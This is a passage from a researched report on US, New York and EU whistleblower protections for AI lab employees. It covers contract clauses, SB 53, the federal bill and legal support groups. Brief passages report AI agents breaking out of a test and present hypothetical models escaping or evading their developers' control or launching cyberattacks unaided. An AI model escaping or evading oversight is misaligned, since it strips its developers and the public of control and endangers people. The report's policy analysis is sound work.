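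Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in contracts that govern confidential information. A company that doesn't can still sue an employee, but can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from her under the Act. OpenAI's release contains no such notice, although the confidentiality agreement attached to it might. Kohn's firm also cited this law against OpenAI, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*.

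The immunity lets Ruth show a lawyer the failed safeguard trials and ask whether her lab has broken the law. But it does not cover disclosures to journalists, and it requires a suspected violation of the law, so it may not protect someone worried about a danger that is legal. It also covers only trade secret claims, so her lab might still sue for breach of contract. She would then have to argue that public policy forbids punishing the disclosure.

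### Why a void clause still works, and what arbitration adds

Suppose Ruth signs, and her lawyer tells her there is a 90% chance that the non-disparagement clause is void. If she publishes the article, she earns nothing and has a 10% chance of losing $600,000 in shares, an expected loss of $60,000. The real risk would be higher because, if OpenAI proved a breach of its release, it could claim back the equity, recover damages and its legal costs, and ask for an order to stop her from repeating what she said.

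The clause can keep working without the company suing anyone. If former employees obey it, nobody challenges it, and the next person to leave has no ruling to rely on. One commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* guessed that an opinion from a California employment lawyer would cost in the low thousands of dollars, but that anyone risking massive liability might want a deeper study first. Another suspected that many people never question these agreements because they want a quiet life.

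Arbitration makes it harder for one person's victory to help the next. A private decision-maker resolves the dispute instead of a judge or jury. OpenAI's release sent disputes to JAMS, a private arbitration company, in San Francisco, under California law, and made the arbitrator's decision final. Arbitrators' rulings usually stay private and don't bind later cases. If Ruth won, she would be free to speak, but a colleague with an identical contract might never hear of it and would have to bring a separate case.

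Under the release, the two sides split the arbitrator's costs equally, which is a much bigger burden for an individual than for OpenAI. The loser generally pays the winner's legal fees, which favours an employee with a strong case and enough money to see it through. The arbitration clause still allows employees to complain to government agencies. It also allows either side to ask a court for an urgent order, so a lab might try to have a judge block an article before any arbitrator has heard the dispute. Someone who refused to sign the release would not be bound by its arbitration clause, though her employment papers might contain another.

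### Paying someone to break a valid promise

Ruth is still bound by the confidentiality agreement she signed when she joined. She made that promise in exchange for the job, and employers routinely ask for it. California's section 12964.5 specifically allows employers to protect trade secrets, and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. The federal rules let her take certain information to certain people, but she still has a duty to keep it from everyone else.

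Now suppose a donor who admires Ruth's article offers her $600,000, the full value of her shares, to publish the confidential test results as well. The donor can be liable for inducing a breach of contract even without having signed anything, which would give the lab a second defendant with more money than Ruth. In California, the lab would have to prove that a valid contract existed, that the donor knew of it and intended to cause a breach, and that a breach resulted and caused harm. The donor's offer would supply much of the evidence.

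A donor who saw the results before publication could also be sued under trade secret law, because persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy counts as an improper means of obtaining a secret, just as theft and bribery do. The payment might also help a prosecutor, since the federal crime of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and Ruth would gain $600,000. The donor could argue that the danger to the public justified the offer, but the lab would reply that Ruth could have gone to an official in confidence.

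Paying for a defence is different because the money does not buy the disclosure. If the donor pays a lawyer to advise Ruth, the lawyer may well tell her to keep the results to herself, and the donor still pays. If the lab sues after she has published them by her own decision, paying her legal bills can't have caused the breach. The forum members who wanted to compensate Kokotajlo ran even less risk, since he had broken no agreement.

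Offers in between are harder to judge. A donor might promise in advance to cover all Ruth's legal costs and lost income if she publishes. A court could treat this much like the $600,000, even though it resembles a defence fund, because the money depends on her breaking the contract and removes her main reason to keep it. A fund that pays for advice to any lab employee, whatever the employee then decides, is much safer.

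The donor's risk also depends on which promise Ruth breaks. If the donor pays her only to write about public facts, and the non-disparagement clause is void, she has no valid contract to breach. The donor would need to be fairly confident that the clause is void before paying, and would be relying on the same untested arguments as Ruth.

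## Which warnings the law protects

Ruth's confidentiality agreement is valid, so she can safely report the failed safeguard trials only if a statute makes her report a protected disclosure. Such statutes set conditions on who makes the report, what it is about, who receives it and what the person making it believes. A report usually gets no protection if it fails any of these conditions.

Suppose a pharmacist in California tells state inspectors that her hospital is dispensing expired drugs, which the rules forbid. The law protects her because she is an employee reporting a violation to a government agency, and she has seen the labels. She keeps that protection even if the manufacturer misprinted the dates, because her belief only had to be reasonable. The law would not protect her if she had posted photographs of the labels online instead, because the public is not on its list of recipients.

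The laws differ little on belief. They differ a great deal on the other three conditions.

### The 2024 letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A lab that releases a model its own testers consider dangerous may break no law, and a tester who reports the release may have no protection.

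The letter asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics through their vested equity.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
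- They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request goes furthest. The signatories wanted employees to be free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed, and accepted that staff should try that process first once it did.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. The four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee who signed openly. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

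OpenAI responded that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. These partly met the second request, but both were inside the company.

### California

California's general whistleblower law does not mention dangers that are legal, which is the gap the letter described. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024) bars employers from retaliating against an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law applies in every industry and protects people whose job is to report problems, such as safety testers. But it exempts an employer's actions against employees who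 violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a lab could argue that this exemption covers most test results.

In September 2025 the state added SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. Employees can't always tell whether their lab qualifies. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More labs have probably crossed the thresholds since.

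SB 53 helps whistleblowers partly by making more conduct illegal. Its full text, in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The developer's report on each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can fine it up to $1 million per violation. An employee who reports a breach of these duties is reporting a violation of law, so section 1102.5 protects her whatever her job is.

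The report from Ruth's lab mentions no outside experts. If the lab's promise of outside testing is part of its framework under SB 53, she has reasonable cause to suspect a violation and can take her concern to the Attorney General.

SB 53 also protects some warnings about lawful conduct, but only from "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

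- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that the definition excludes cyberattacks that a person directs the model to commit, however much damage they do. It therefore excludes the danger Ruth knows most about, unless her results also suggest that the model could attack on its own.

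The law gives an employee who qualifies useful help in court (FindLaw 2026). She has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award her legal fees if she wins. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports with their directors every quarter. These requirements meet part of the 2024 letter's second request.

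The civil penalty for retaliation is weak by comparison. It is at most $10,000 per violation and goes to the employee under section 1102.5. LawAI doubts that this would deter a company with revenue of $500 million, though damages from a lawsuit could be larger. A covered employee's report to the Attorney General could be protected, but LawAI warns that the office has no clear mandate to intervene if the reported danger is legal.

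### How many people SB 53 covers

Legislators amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before it became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including some from that round. The changes removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum fine for breaking the Act's other rules from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. According to the analysis, outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have no protection.

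*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called the definition of a covered employee "quite narrow" and complained that the law lacked a proper set of remedies.

The complaint about remedies is overstated, given the Act's provisions on legal fees, temporary relief and the burden of proof. How many employees the Act covers depends on how courts read the definition, and LawAI sets out a broad and a narrow reading. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property. On the broad reading, anyone who works on information security could therefore be responsible for addressing that risk,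 and a large share of a lab's staff might be covered. On the narrow reading, the Act would cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks.

SB 53's supporters do not seem to have answered the criticism directly. In its letter backing the bill, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic praises the bill's "clear whistleblower protections" without discussing who gets them. LawAI comes closest to a reply. It thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and that these employees are likely to make the best-informed reports. The Act also leaves section 1102.5 intact, so other employees can still report violations of the law. The critics' case is strongest for contractors, who get no protection, and for employees outside safety work who notice a danger that breaks no law.

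An unclear definition is a problem because an employee has to decide whether to report before a court has ruled on whether she is covered. The lab's method of telling staff about their rights may give her a clue. It can either post a notice in the workplace or write to each covered employee once a year. If she receives a letter, the lab will find it hard to argue later that she was not covered.

### New York

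New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a whistleblower section that protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. The amended Act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists no section on whistleblowers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

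The loss matters less than it would in California, because New York's general whistleblower law is broader. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects an employee who reports a violation of law, or an activity that she reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not list the ways the harm must come about. It also covers former employees, and independent contractors who are not themselves employers (Justia, *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition*, 2022). According to Columbia University's notice to its staff, the law also protects reports made as part of the job.

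Section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or a public body. An employee must make a good faith effort to notify her employer before going to a public body, according to the text in Case Western Reserve University's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025). The law makes exceptions, for example where the danger is imminent and serious.

Once RAISE takes effect, breaking it will be a violation of law, so section 740 should also protect people who report those violations. But most lab employees work in California and can't simply choose to be covered by New York's law.

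### The federal bill

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who warn of a danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has for decades protected federal government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would extend a similar standard to people who work on AI.

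According to Bullock and Arnold, the bill covers reports that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign state or criminals steal a model's weights or a lab's algorithmic secrets. Employees could report to appropriate government officials or inside the company, and no contract could waive their rights. The bill would not protect employees who went to the media or a watchdog group.

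Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had warned a government body that the company's agents might break out of a test, as they later did in July 2026. It is unclear whether current law would have protected this person. SB 53 would have required the employee to have reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe above the Act's threshold, whereas a substantial and specific danger would have been enough under the federal bill.

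The original bill is before the Senate's health and labour committee, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, has whistleblower provisions too. All three were still proposals on 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the defence bill gave the protections their best chance of a vote.

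Congress could also weaken existing protection by overriding state AI laws, as the White House has asked it to do. A coalition of whistleblower groups, joined by individuals including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Russell, opposed this in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They argued that employees would be left with a right to report violations "of laws that no longer exist". They wanted the federal bill, but not in exchange for the state laws. That exchange would be bad for Ruth, because her report about the missing outside experts depends on SB 53 having made the lab's framework binding.

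### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through their own laws, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. It covers contractors, volunteers, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Whoever receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months (Ganz and Koch, *AI Whistleblowing Law*, 2026).

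The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, extends the directive to breaches of its own rules from 2 August 2026. The AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, has a dedicated reporting channel that Ganz and Koch both advised on. The directive still covers only breaches, so it doesn't close the gap the way New York's law does. But the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so many safety failures are breaches.

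The directive differs from American law most in how it treats public disclosure. It can protect someone who goes to the press if earlier reports brought no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. These rights mainly help lab staff in places like Paris or Dublin, since Google DeepMind's employees in London depend on British law.

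| Law | Who can report | What about | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees | Catastrophic risks, violations of the Act | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | In force since January 2026 |
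| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors, public bodies | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | No whistleblower section | | | From January 2027 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and former employees; contractors in the defence bill version | Substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses, violations of law | Government officials, the company | Proposed, as of August 2026 |
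| EU directive and AI Act | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors | Breaches of listed EU law | The company, authorities, sometimes the public | AI Act breaches from August 2026 |

### What reformers and employers want

Ganz and Koch's guide, published in July 2026, is a list of what a good AI whistleblower law should contain. They would protect any report of a danger to public health, safety or national security, however the harm might come about, and would settle for SB 53's threshold only as a lower bar. They would cover contractors, board members, former employees and outside evaluators. Their other main recommendations concern what happens after a report:

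- If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, the law should presume retaliation.
- Fines should be a share of the company's revenue, and managers who retaliate should face criminal penalties.
- Employers should not be able to force a whistleblower into arbitration before she can seek relief.
- Compensation should explicitly include lost equity.
- Foreign employees should be allowed to stay in the country while they pursue a claim.
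- Agencies that receive reports should have AI experts available.

According to self-reported figures cited in the guide, median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An award that covered only salary would leave out that equity, worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Visas matter too, because someone who loses the right to live in the United States will struggle to pursue a case there.

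Employers object most to protecting warnings about conduct that is legal. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that SB 53 rewrote a robust law for a single industry. They said existing law is clear because it protects reports of illegal acts, whereas a phrase like "specific and substantial danger" is subjective, especially in research, where experts may disagree about what counts as a risk.

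The letter is less convincing where it claims that other laws already fill the gap. Its two examples are a California statute on unsafe working conditions, which would not obviously cover a danger to people outside the company, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose whistleblower protection mainly concerns fraud against shareholders and related financial offences.

The worry about vagueness deserves more weight, although similar wording has worked for federal employees for decades and New York applies it to private companies. Vagueness is also a problem for whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill would probably not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms", and many AI warnings are forecasts about models that have not yet hurt anyone. An employee might sincerely believe that a model two generations away could escape human control, yet be unable to describe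 a danger specific enough for a court.

The other main reason for limits is the risk that trade secrets will reach competitors. Restricting who may receive a report greatly reduces this risk, because recipients such as the Attorney General don't compete with AI companies. Ganz and Koch don't ask American legislators to protect public disclosure either, because they say such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. That claim is too strong if it includes government employees. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about security cuts, but no similar protection covers lab employees.

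### Four invented warnings

**A false safety claim.** A large lab announces that outside experts tested its newest model, as its framework requires. An accountant who would have paid the experts knows that the lab hired none, and she tells California's Attorney General. The law protects her because SB 53 forbids false statements about compliance with the framework, and section 1102.5 covers employees who report violations, even if they have no safety role. The lab could defend its announcement as a reasonable mistake made in good faith, but she would still be protected as long as she had reasonable cause to believe the announcement broke the law. Before SB 53, she would have had trouble naming a law that it broke.

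If Ruth made the same report and attached the results of the failed trials, the lab could invoke the trade secret exemption in section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exemption, so Ruth would have good reason to argue that she is a covered employee. She could also leave the results out, because the false claim can be proved without them.

**A skipped test that no rule requires.** A lab cancels a test of whether its new model can carry out a cyberattack unaided. The lab never promised the test in its framework, and no American law requires it. A tester reports the cancellation to the Attorney General. Section 1102.5 does not protect her, because nothing illegal has happened. SB 53 might, if she is a covered employee, but she needs reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger, and the cancellation shows only that the lab doesn't know whether the model poses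 one. She would have a better case if the previous model had broken into practice networks and the new one was clearly more capable.

In California she is probably unprotected. In New York she would still need evidence of a danger, but the danger would not have to involve 50 victims or a model acting alone. In the EU a rule probably requires a test of this kind, so the lab's decision might itself be a breach she could report.

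Suppose a self-employed red-teamer finds that a model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, and tells the lab. The lab releases the model anyway, he alerts the Attorney General, and the lab ends his contract. He has reported the kind of danger SB 53 describes to the right official, but California's whistleblower laws do not cover him because he is a contractor. His best hope is to persuade a court that he was really an employee, which LawAI thinks might be possible for someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract.

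Section 740 would probably protect him if he did the same work in New York, because he is an individual contractor who employs nobody, he reasonably fears a substantial and specific danger, and he notified the lab first. The defence bill version of the federal protections would also cover him. If he worked for a testing company instead, section 740 would stop that company from punishing him, but the lab might still be allowed to stop working with the company.

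Suppose an engineer on a lab's safety team sends a newspaper confidential results showing that a model repeatedly escaped its developers' control. She is a covered employee and the danger may well be catastrophic, so SB 53 would very likely have protected her if she had sent the results to the Attorney General. But California's laws, New York's laws and the federal bill don't protect reports to newspapers, so the lab can fire her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. Only the EU's rules might help her, and she would have to work in the EU and meet the conditions for going public.

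Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) objects to this outcome, arguing that the law should protect "the warning, not the channel". The 2024 letter's fourth request was for much the same freedom when other channels had failed. The engineer can improve her position by reporting to the Attorney General first. Her report would then be protected even if she later spoke to the newspaper, though the leak itself would not be. If the lab dismissed her, it would have to prove that it did so for the leak alone.

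## What legal support consists of and who provides it

The kinds of legal help open to someone in Ruth's position differ a lot in what they cost and what they can achieve.

### Kinds of help

The cheapest form of legal support is confidential advice before an employee says anything. A lawyer reads the agreements she has signed, tells her which facts are secret and explains who may lawfully hear them. This might take a few hours, and she may well decide afterwards to do nothing.

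A lawyer can also negotiate the exit terms, for example by offering the lab a release of claims without the non-disparagement clause. If the lab refuses and either side sues, the employee needs representation in litigation, which can take years and costs far more than negotiating.

Grants can pay for the employee's own lawyer, court fees and sometimes rent or therapy. A funder could also compensate employees for equity they lose. Forum members proposed this for Kokotajlo before OpenAI let him keep his equity, but none of the organisations described below lists it among the things it pays for.

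Impact litigation is a lawsuit brought partly to set a precedent for others. The donor funding it and the client may want different outcomes. If Ruth's lab offered her the full value of her shares in a private settlement, she might sensibly accept, and the next employee would have no ruling to cite. American professional rules require her lawyer to follow her decision on settlement, even if a donor is paying. A donor can therefore fund two years of litigation without getting a precedent.

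### Privilege and early advice

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential conversations with a lawyer about legal advice out of a lawsuit. If Ruth's lab sued her, it could make her testify about the failed safeguard trials, even if she had discussed them with her lawyer, but not about what she and her lawyer said to each other. The privilege doesn't protect conversations meant to further a crime or fraud.

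Attorney-client privilege does not cover conversations with friends, journalists or most support groups. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps lab employees find lawyers, warns in its *Contact Hub* that conversations with its own staff could come out in later legal proceedings, and it asks people not to describe their concern at all. A lawyer who needs technical help can bring in an expert under the privilege, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*. An employee who wants to discuss confidential test results should therefore find a lawyer before talking to an expert.

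The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* cites a warning from employment lawyer Dave Jochnowitz that clients could harm themselves legally by entering sensitive details into AI tools. His clients increasingly use these tools to write their first emails and case summaries.

AIWI thinks most insiders look for support far too late. The firings at OpenAI in autumn 2026 show that insiders can get into trouble before anyone has published anything. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Koch and two co-authors reported that one of the researchers, Tomek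 Korbak, had been a contact point for an outside evaluator, so talking to outsiders was part of the job.

A lawyer could have told someone in that position beforehand what their job allowed them to discuss and when the company could ask to see their personal phone. The lawyer could also have warned them that deleting messages once a dispute looks likely can itself count as destroying evidence.

### Lessig's clients

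The most prominent help in 2024 came from Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented Frances Haugen after she leaked internal documents from Facebook. After Piper's first report, he offered his services for free. Kokotajlo accepted and passed Lessig's name on to others who felt the same way. By mid-June, Lessig represented 15 former OpenAI employees, up from 10 a week earlier, according to Gazetteer SF's *OpenAI whistleblowers are examining ‘every legal option’*.

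OpenAI had promised to drop its non-disparagement clause, but Lessig said his clients still worried about being sued if they spoke. He was considering both legislation and a lawsuit to secure their freedom to discuss the risks of AI. He would not say what he had advised them.

Lessig's main legal argument was that California treats vested options as wages, and that an employer can't make someone promise silence to collect wages she has already earned. He thought this was "pretty clear", which seems too confident. In a 1999 case involving IBM, a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under California law, but the state's Supreme Court treated restricted shares as wages in 2009. OpenAI's profit units were neither stock options nor restricted shares.

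Sharing a lawyer helped the 15 because Lessig could read all their contracts, which the secrecy clause stopped them from comparing with one another. But the arrangement depended on one professor's spare time and didn't help anyone with living expenses. It isn't publicly known how many clients he eventually took on or how much work he did for them.

### Four organisations

LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) is the closest of the four to the AI safety movement. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, was a litigator for over 15 years. He became general counsel of Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity at the centre of effective altruism, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, according to a profile on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations. LASST's whistleblower fund pays only legal costs, but AIWI's *LASST* lists subpoenas, technical consultants and impact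 litigation among them. Journalists and relatives who help a whistleblower can also apply, but unlike the whistleblower, they have to show financial need.

Psst was set up to let tech workers come forward in groups. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer, previously ran the whistleblower programme at The Signals Network. It started with $400,000 from one grant and $16,000 from individuals, according to Psst's *Re-inventing whistleblowing as collective action*. Psst does not require an employee to show that anyone broke the law, which suits AI cases. According to AIWI's *Psst*, the organisation does not focus on individual labour disputes but will refer people to other lawyers.

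The Signals Network is older and covers many industries. Journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers founded it, and much of its work is for people who have given information to reporters. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, so some money from the AI safety movement reaches whistleblowers through a group outside the movement. An application for a grant takes a day or two, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*, and the applicant's assets may count against her.

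AIWI does not represent anyone or run its own fund. The former tech entrepreneurs Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl lead it, and a German whistleblowing charity, Whistleblower Netzwerk, hosts it. Its main service is Third Opinion, which it announced in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), when it was called OAISIS. An employee sends an anonymous question that contains no confidential information, and AIWI finds independent experts to answer it. In AIWI's example, Tom works at a lab that does not publish its safety tests, and he asks only whether a lab should publish them. Ruth could ask how long a competent team needs to test a model for hacking ability, without mentioning that her own team got nine days.

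| | LASST's fund | Psst | The Signals Network | AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2024 | September 2024 | 2017 | Early 2024 |
| Known funders | Unknown | Silicon Valley Community Fund, individuals | MacArthur Foundation, Future of Life Institute, Knight Foundation, New York Times and others | Unknown |
| Who can apply | AI insiders, including contractors, and their supporters, for US legal problems | Current and former tech insiders anywhere | People with public-interest information in many sectors, anywhere | People working at the frontier of AI |
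| What it pays for | Lawyers, court costs, technical experts, impact litigation | Legal costs, living costs, security, mental health care | Legal costs, living costs, security, mental health care, temporary relocation, career help | Nothing directly |
| Main limits | No living costs, security, therapy, career help or media advice | Limited money for outside lawyers | No long-term living costs | No privileged advice |

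Most of these details come from AIWI's profiles of the other three groups, all of which AIWI recommends to employees. The groups know each other well. Amber Scorah, another of Psst's founders, and Koch wrote the October 2026 article about OpenAI's firings together. The profiles are useful for learning which cases each group accepts, but they aren't independent reviews of the groups' work.

Other organisations may suit some cases better. AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid* describes a legal nonprofit that charges only a small share of any SEC award. The nonprofit gives no grants and asks for at least a suspicion of lawbreaking. Google DeepMind's staff in London could call Protect, a charity that advises on about 3,000 cases a year under British whistleblowing law.

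The Signals Network publishes the best figures on how many people get help. Its *Impact Report 2025* (2026) counts 556 requests in 2025 and 79 people supported, about one in seven. All but one of the 79 stayed anonymous, and the report does not give the number who worked at AI labs. *Big numbers. Bigger stakes* (2026), also from the group, records another 220 people asking for help in the first three months of 2026. Funding has not easily kept pace with demand. In mid-2025 the group considered cutting its protection programme and fund, according to its *289% increase in 2025!* (2025).

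Psst received roughly 100 requests in its first year, Gibson says in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. One came from Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who later sued its parent company, Meta. Psst advised Baig and found an employment lawyer to take his case at no cost to him. There are no public totals for how much money Psst has given whistleblowers, or for how many people LASST has helped and how much money it has given them.

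### How Psst matches workers

Psst's most unusual service addresses people's reluctance to be the first to raise a concern. Five engineers may be worried about the same model, each believing they are the only one, and if one of them speaks up, the company has only one person to punish.

An employee can leave her concern in the Psst Safe, an encrypted online deposit box that Psst launched in January 2025. As TIME described the original version, she chooses her industry, employer and subject from menus, and can either ask for a lawyer immediately or have Psst wait until someone else submits a similar concern. If Psst's lawyers find a match and both people agree, the lawyers put them in touch, and the two can decide whether to go to a journalist, a regulator or a court.

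The Safe has weak points. A Psst lawyer holds the key that decrypts the deposits, and TIME noted that an opponent could sue to get it. Legal privilege should defeat such a suit, but it wouldn't stop someone who ignores the courts. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that staff were still matching deposits by hand in August 2025.

Engineers at Harvard have built a prototype that would remove the need for a lawyer in the first step. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* explains that the software encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and stores them on independent servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough reports name the same company and type of issue. With a threshold of three, nobody could read an employee's report until two colleagues had filed matching ones.

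This is safer than trusting one person with a key, but it makes matching depend on the labels. If Ruth files her report under cybersecurity and a teammate files one about the same tests under AI safety, the software will miss a match that a lawyer reading both would see immediately. It can also match unrelated complaints if two people choose the same label. Checking that depositors work at the company keeps out strangers, but not a loyal manager who wants to know who has been complaining.

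Fifty-five employees had used the beta version of the Safe by the end of Psst's first year, and Gibson reported at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away. That makes sense for someone like Ruth, whose deadline would probably pass long before a colleague appeared.

### Whether LASST's fund is still open

LASST is still operating, but it is unclear whether its whistleblower fund is. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, last changed on 3 April 2026, marks the fund as inactive, but AIWI still listed the fund in July, with instructions for contacting it.

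The directory is not very reliable. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* (2026) wrongly names Psst as the parent organisation of AIWI's funding guide. AIWI's listing is also weak evidence that the funds still have money, because a page can stay online after a fund runs out, and its comparison of the three funds is marked as last changed in November 2025.

LASST itself was active in the summer of 2026. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a page the privacy group updated on 7 July, records that LASST had filed a court brief defending a California law on AI training data. LASST's donation profile describes its court briefs, advocacy and research but does not mention the fund. This omission is only weak evidence that the fund has closed, because the profile's account of OpenAI's restructuring stops in 2025, which suggests it is out of date.

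The fund may have closed, paused or started publicizing itself less. An employee can find out by sending one careful email from a personal account. She shouldn't turn down other help on the assumption that LASST will pay.

### What cases cost, and lawyers who work for a share

AIWI estimates that legal fees in retaliation cases range from $20,000 to $200,000, and that whistleblowers' annual income is 7% to 10% lower afterward. These figures cover whistleblowing in general, and cases against AI labs may cost more because the companies are rich and can add trade secret claims. A disclosure without a long dispute can be much cheaper. John Tye, who founded Whistleblower Aid, paid $13,000 in legal fees in 2014 after exposing government surveillance practices, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Wake of MIT-Epstein News, ‘Whistleblower Aid’ Sees Uptick in Informants* (2019).

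Some lawyers work on contingency, which means they charge no hourly fee and take a share of whatever the client wins. They need a case with a good chance of producing a large sum. A report to the SEC may qualify because the agency can pay a reward. If the SEC collected $5 million from a lab that had deceived its investors, the award would be between $500,000 and $1.5 million. A lawyer with a one-third share would get $167,000 to $500,000.

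Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, the whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers and pays the lawyer an agreed part of that. AIWI's guide says that lawyers in clear cases receive 15% to 30% of the recovery, which appears to confuse the lawyer's share with the client's.

A contingency lawyer is unlikely to take a case about a dangerous but legal model, because nobody will pay a penalty. Cases about illegal contracts can also be unattractive because the fines may be too small. Foot Locker's, for example, was far below the $1 million required for an SEC award. The SEC has also become a less promising source of fees. It awarded only $60 million to whistleblowers in fiscal 2025, which Debevoise calls a steep decline.

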